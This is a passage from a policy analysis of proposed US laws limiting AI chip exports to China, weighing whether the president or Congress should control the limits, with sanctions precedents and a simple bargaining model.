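| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | A reward program for tips | Congress only, but the secretary can refuse to pay | Awards are optional | Almost nothing |

Suppose Trump wants to offer Xi Jinping 100,000 chips at a summit in April 2027. Under Public Law 119-34, BIS could approve the licenses the same day. If the buyers were Alibaba and Tencent, BIS could leave them out of its annual report. The whistleblower program wouldn't apply, because a licensed sale is legal. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the chips' location. Under S. 4456, BIS would have to refuse the licenses if the chips were B200s. If they were H200s, it could approve the licenses only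 after the strategy had reached Congress, officials had made four certifications and 30 days had passed.

Reports and rewards do restrain officials in one way, by making it harder for an administration to ignore smuggling as a concession. S. 1473 would require BIS to investigate every credible tip, although officials could still decline to impose a fine.

### The case for limits a president can't trade

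If China knows that the US will trade chip controls for relief from some other pressure, it has a reason to create that pressure. In 2025 China restricted rare earth exports and got the affiliates rule suspended. This tactic is less rewarding when only Congress can lift a control, because the president can't agree to lift it in a deal.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who visibly can't give something up may get better terms on everything else. Under S. 4456, a US official could tell Chinese counterparts that Blackwell chips were not negotiable and discuss only the H200.

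Discretion also attracts lobbying. Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million against the GAIN AI Act, an amount equal to about 0.2% of the $2.4 billion of chips the company sold to China in one quarter. A statute would move some of the lobbying to Congress, where Nvidia has already won once, but the company would need to persuade many more people.

Companies would also find it easier to plan. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after one letter from the government, and exporters now learn two months at a time whether they must investigate their customers' owners. But this benefit would come later, because S. 4456 would cancel existing licenses on the day it became law, a change as abrupt as any BIS has made.

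### The case for limits a president can trade

If nobody can lift an export control, the US can't trade it for concessions. The Chinese government would have no reason to give up something Washington wants in order to get Blackwell chips, because it wouldn't get them. The control may still be worth having for the computing power it denies China.

If a confrontation over Taiwan began to escalate, a president might want to offer relief from chip controls within days. A 30-day notice would be too slow for that, even for the chips that S. 4456 lets BIS license.

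A statute can also remain in force after the reason for it has gone, as the computer and satellite laws did. Regulations become outdated too, but officials can change them without a politically difficult vote in Congress.

### A small bargaining example

Both arguments are about what the Chinese government expects. Suppose it values permission to buy a batch of Blackwell chips at 10, in arbitrary units, and would lose 6 by making the concession Washington wants, perhaps a long-term guarantee of rare earth supplies. Let *q* be the chance that China gets the chips if it makes the concession, and *p* the chance that it gets them if it refuses.

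Conceding is worth 10*q* − 6 to Beijing and refusing is worth 10*p*. It will concede only if

10*q* − 6 > 10*p*, which means *q* − *p* > 0.6.

The probabilities below are invented, but they show how the legal form could matter.

| Who can lift the limit | *q* | *p* | *q* − *p* | Does Beijing concede? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, by regulation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| Only Congress | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
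| The president, after certifying the concession | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Yes |

A president with full discretion can deliver the chips but can't convince Beijing that it would lose anything by refusing to make the concession. Beijing sees an even chance of getting the chips without conceding, so it waits. Under a rigid statute, Beijing gains little whether it concedes or refuses. The third arrangement works because Beijing gets the chips only if it makes the concession.

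This assumes that Americans want the deal. Anyone who thinks Blackwell chips in China would do more harm than a rare earth guarantee is worth should prefer the second row, where no deal happens. Much of the dispute over flexibility is about whether such a deal is worth making. Chris McGuire opposes all AI chip exports to China, so he loses nothing if Congress makes it impossible to offer them in a deal.

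The example also assumes that Beijing badly wants the chips. If their value to Beijing fell from 10 to 5, *q* − *p* would have to exceed 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2. That is impossible, so no legal design could produce a deal.

### What sanctions laws show

For about fifty years, Congress has limited presidents' power to lift economic penalties. The Jackson-Vanik amendment, part of a trade law that President Ford signed in January 1975, denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main target was the Soviet Union, which was stopping many Jews from leaving. The president could waive the penalty for a year at a time after receiving assurances about emigration, an arrangement that resembles the third row of the example.

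The Soviet government rejected the bargain that same month and withdrew from a trade agreement with the United States. It objected to a public condition on what it considered a domestic matter, and Congress had also capped the credits it could expect. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973, but only about 13,000 in 1975. The number rose to 51,000 in 1979 and fell below 1,000 in 1984, while the law stayed the same. Relations between the two governments probably affected emigration more than the amendment did.

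Other governments accepted the terms. Romania and Hungary got waivers in the 1970s, and presidents renewed China's every year from 1980 until it received permanent normal trade status. The waiver made *q* high enough for governments that could tolerate the public condition. Moscow's refusal suggests that writing a demand into law can make it harder for a government to agree to it, and the Dutch government has the same complaint about the MATCH Act.

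Jackson-Vanik also lasted much too long. President Clinton found Russia in full compliance in 1994, but Congress didn't stop applying the law to Russia until December 2012, after Russia had joined the World Trade Organization and American exporters stood to lose from the old rule. Russia had normal tariffs in the meantime, subject to yearly reviews, so the delay did limited economic damage. But Moscow learned from it that meeting an American condition might not end the penalty.

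Congress used a different method in the 2017 law on sanctions against Russia, Iran and North Korea, which passed 419 to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate. Before significantly easing sanctions on Russia, the president must report to Congress and wait 30 days, or 60 for reports sent between July 10 and September 7. The Senate's AI OVERWATCH bill has the same waiting periods and summer dates.

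The law's main test came in December 2018, when the Treasury announced that it would lift sanctions on the aluminum producer Rusal and two related companies. Oleg Deripaska, the Russian businessman who controlled them, had agreed to cut his stake in the parent company from about 70% to below 45%. The House voted 362 to 53 for a resolution to block the decision. In the Senate, 57 members voted to advance the same resolution, three short of the 60 needed, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019.

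A 30-day review did not stop a bargain that most members in both chambers disliked, but it forced officials to defend the terms in public, which may have encouraged them to get a real change of ownership first. S. 4456 would create similar pressure over the H200, though it would not provide a special procedure for a vote.

Syria is the best example of a quick reversal. The Caesar Act, which Congress passed inside the fiscal 2020 defense act, imposed sanctions on foreigners who did business with Bashar al-Assad's government and was due to expire after five years. Assad fell on December 8, 2024. About two weeks later, President Biden signed a defense act that extended the sanctions to the end of 2029. Negotiators had settled that text before Assad fell.

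Trump decided in May 2025 to lift sanctions on Syria, but he could suspend the Caesar Act's sanctions for only 180 days at a time. Investors had little reason to put money into a power station if the sanctions could return six months later. Congress repealed the law in the fiscal 2026 defense act, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The act also required regular reports on the new Syrian government's conduct.

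Repeal took about a year after Assad's fall, compared with eighteen years for Russia under Jackson-Vanik. The president wanted it, and the government Congress had meant to punish no longer existed. A future president who wanted to relax chip limits would be asking Congress to help a government that both parties regard as a rival, so Russia is probably the better precedent.

### How much China still needs American chips

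The value of any bargain over chips depends on how well China can do without US chips. Opponents of the bills, including former congressman Todd Tiahrt in Townhall, cite the 572,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the chips are.

Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to published estimates, which is a TPP of 12,480. Huawei plans for the newer 950PR to perform 1,000 trillion at 8 bits, a TPP of 8,000. The 572,000 chips would match the peak processing power of about 451,000 H200s if all were 910Cs, or about 289,000 if all were 950PRs. The real mix probably includes both, along with older and slower models.

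Khawam's estimate for 2026 implied that all Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s that year. Even by the lower total, Huawei alone may have shipped most of that amount in six months. Not all of those shipments were necessarily Chinese production, though, because some of the chips may contain dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through front companies. If so, part of the growth resulted from weak enforcement.

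Peak speed also overstates how useful some of these chips are. Huawei planned a memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second for the 950PR, a third of the H200's 4,800. A chip with slow memory spends more time waiting for data, particularly when it runs a large model for many users.

Export requests are the best evidence that Chinese companies still want American chips. Exporters asked BIS for permission to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, almost six times as many as Huawei shipped in the first half of the year. Buyers may have inflated their orders because they expected cuts, but even half that number would be almost three times Huawei's shipments. The Chinese government seems to value the chips less than these companies do, since it held back purchases that Washington had approved.

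The gap could narrow. In its September 2025 road map, Huawei promised a chip with a TPP of 16,000 in late 2027 and one of 32,000 in late 2028, well above the 21,000 at which S. 4456 bans American chips. If the strategy reached Congress in March 2027, BIS could first raise that limit in March 2029, a few months after Huawei's second chip is due. The waiting period is therefore about right if Huawei keeps to its schedule and somewhat cautious if Huawei falls behind. But the limit should depend on how many such chips Huawei can make, which a road map can't show.

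### A freeze, and what happens when it ends

Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act in early December 2025, just before Trump announced the H200 sales. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) says the bill would extend existing restrictions for more than two years. For 30 months, Commerce would have to refuse licenses for chips more advanced than those China could already buy. After that, it could change the rules a month after briefing Congress.

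The bill is simple and would have blocked the H200 if Congress had passed it immediately. But a freeze preserves whatever rules are in force, so passing one now would lock in the January 2026 policy that lets BIS approve H200s. To return to the stricter limits, Congress would have to specify an earlier date or write out the thresholds, as S. 4456 does.

A known end date also tells Beijing how long it has to wait. In the bargaining example, conceding is worth 10 − 6 = 4 if China is certain to get the chips. Suppose their value halves every two years as better ones appear, and the ban is sure to lapse on schedule. Waiting is then worth:

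- 5.9 if the ban lasts 18 months
- 4.2 if it lasts 30 months
- 1.8 if it lasts five years

On these assumptions, Beijing would wait out an 18-month ban, come close to conceding under the SAFE Chips Act, and concede under a five-year ban. The 18-month ban looks more flexible but gives US negotiators less leverage. Beijing would gain less by waiting if it thought Congress might renew the ban. Press accounts disagree about whether the final AI OVERWATCH text has an 18-month limit, so the wording is worth checking.

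An expiry date is meant to make Congress reconsider a policy, but as the Syria case shows, members can extend a provision deep inside a defense act without debating it. A short deadline would probably work better if the law also required a public assessment.

### A standard that moves every year

The SCALE Act, introduced in the House on April 15, 2026, is meant to make Commerce, in coordination with the director of national intelligence, set "a rolling annual standard" for chip sales to certain countries, according to the physics institute AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026). Officials would update the standard through a process fixed by Congress.

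To see how such a standard might work, suppose Commerce allowed exports of American chips up to 10% more powerful than the best chip China makes in volume. The 10% is an assumption, and the later rows rely on Huawei's road map.

| Date | Best Chinese chip (TPP) | Limit for US chips | H200 (15,832) | B200 (36,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 12,480 | 13,728 | Banned | Banned |
| Late 2027 | 16,000 | 17,600 | Allowed | Banned |
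| Late 2028 | 32,000 | 35,200 | Allowed | Banned, narrowly |

This would avoid the problem with the 1997 computer law, in which the figure written into the statute never changed. It would also let American companies compete with Huawei's best chips soon after those chips appeared. In return, Nvidia would have to accept that China couldn't buy the H200 today.

The main difficulty is measuring Huawei's progress, because Nvidia would gain from a generous estimate and Beijing could exaggerate Chinese production to loosen the American limit. Involving the intelligence agencies would help. Someone would also have to decide how many chips count as "in volume", and a few thousand expensive chips from a troubled production line shouldn't be enough.

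A rolling standard would also remove most of the limit's bargaining value. The limit would rise when Huawei improved, regardless of how Beijing behaved, so Chinese negotiators would have no reason to offer anything in exchange for an increase. The approach suits someone who wants to keep China slightly behind, but not a president who wants to trade a higher limit for concessions.

### Waivers and certifications

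A waiver comes closest to the third row of the bargaining example, but its value depends on who certifies what. The GAIN AI Act would have relied on exporters to certify their own sales. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, a company would have had to state that it had offered the chips to Americans first, had no backlog of American orders, gave foreigners no better price and wasn't helping a foreign buyer compete with Americans outside that buyer's home market. BIS could have checked the first three statements against company records, but the fourth was a prediction about the buyer's business.

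S. 4456 would put the burden on officials instead. Each notice would need the four certifications, a technical assessment of the sale's effect on American leadership in AI, and any alternative assessment by the director of national intelligence. A written disagreement from the intelligence agencies would be much more useful to Congress than Commerce's opinion of its own decision.

Neither AI OVERWATCH nor the SAFE Chips Act has a waiver that depends on a Chinese concession. Under S. 4456, BIS could raise the limits after two years if it found no harm to national security, even if China had conceded nothing. The MATCH Act sets a somewhat similar condition for allies, in that the United States would drop its controls over their exports once they adopted matching ones.

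Congress could write something similar for China. It could, for example, let a president license a fixed quantity of otherwise banned chips after certifying a specific, verifiable concession and waiting 60 days. The permission would end automatically if China broke the agreement. Supporters of a complete ban would reasonably object that any exception invites pressure to use it. A president eager to sell could describe a vague promise as a concession, and ECRA would shield the certification from most court challenges.

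Last year's defense act shows another way to divide the work between Congress and the executive branch. It wrote an existing program on American investment in sensitive foreign technology into statute and widened it to cover areas such as hypersonic systems. Mondaq's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* explains that Congress left the technical details to the Treasury, which has 450 days to issue regulations. The deadline is in mid-March 2027. The president can't abolish the program by rule, but officials can update its definitions. Congress also authorized $150 million a year for the program in fiscal 2026 and 2027, nearly two-thirds of BIS's total annual funding.

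### Where the main players stand on the package

The White House has helped shape the bills without endorsing them. In November, Brian Mast said the White House had added the provisions on overseas data centers to AI OVERWATCH, The Korea Times reported, and officials also gave technical advice on the MATCH Act. In January, by contrast, David Sacks endorsed a post accusing AI OVERWATCH of trying to limit Trump's authority, according to Newsmax. Mast's bill would have let Congress block licenses but not grant them, although the activist Laura Loomer warned at the time that a Democratic House could "greenlight" chip sales to China.

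Trump will probably sign the defense act. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that the president wants the defense money, including funds for the war in Iran, and will have to accept almost anything attached to it. That is a little too strong, since Trump vetoed the defense act in December 2020 over unrelated provisions. Congress overrode him then, but this year the House passed its version by only four votes, so supporters couldn't count on overriding another veto.

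The president could also sign the act and dispute parts of it. When Trump signed the 2017 sanctions law, he called it "significantly flawed" and said some provisions were unconstitutional. A constitutional objection to the chip limits would be weak, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. It might be stronger against the MATCH Act's instructions on negotiating with allies.

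Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the package's chip provisions. The Korea Times cited a report that Nvidia was among the strongest opponents of limits on Chinese use of overseas data centers. Sales to those data centers may matter more to Nvidia than direct sales to China, since the company already tells investors to expect no revenue from China.

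The US Chamber of Commerce wants Congress to finish the defense act. Its October *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) backed changes to military purchasing and opposed limits on defense contractors' share buybacks. The Chamber's support for the act is not an endorsement of the chip limits, because a business group can accept provisions it dislikes to get the larger bill.

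Giovanni Rocco of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports tighter controls, presents the three bills as a package in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. A good argument for passing them together is that a chip ban makes smuggling more profitable, and Chinese factories could replace some of the banned chips if they kept getting new machines.

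Many supporters also distrust the president as a negotiator. Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, held a news conference about Trump's meeting with Xi on September 23. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that they were pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi. Warren had asked Trump to confirm that Jensen Huang would not take part in the negotiations, according to Mills. For these senators, taking chips out of the talks is one of the bills' main benefits.

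Beijing objects to all three bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the defense act a domestic American matter but rejected its "negative content about China". Liu also warned of damage to global supply chains and urged the United States to stop politicizing trade and technology. The protest doesn't show how much Beijing would concede to avoid the limits, because a government that wanted Blackwell chips and one that mainly wanted to protect Huawei would both have reason to make it.
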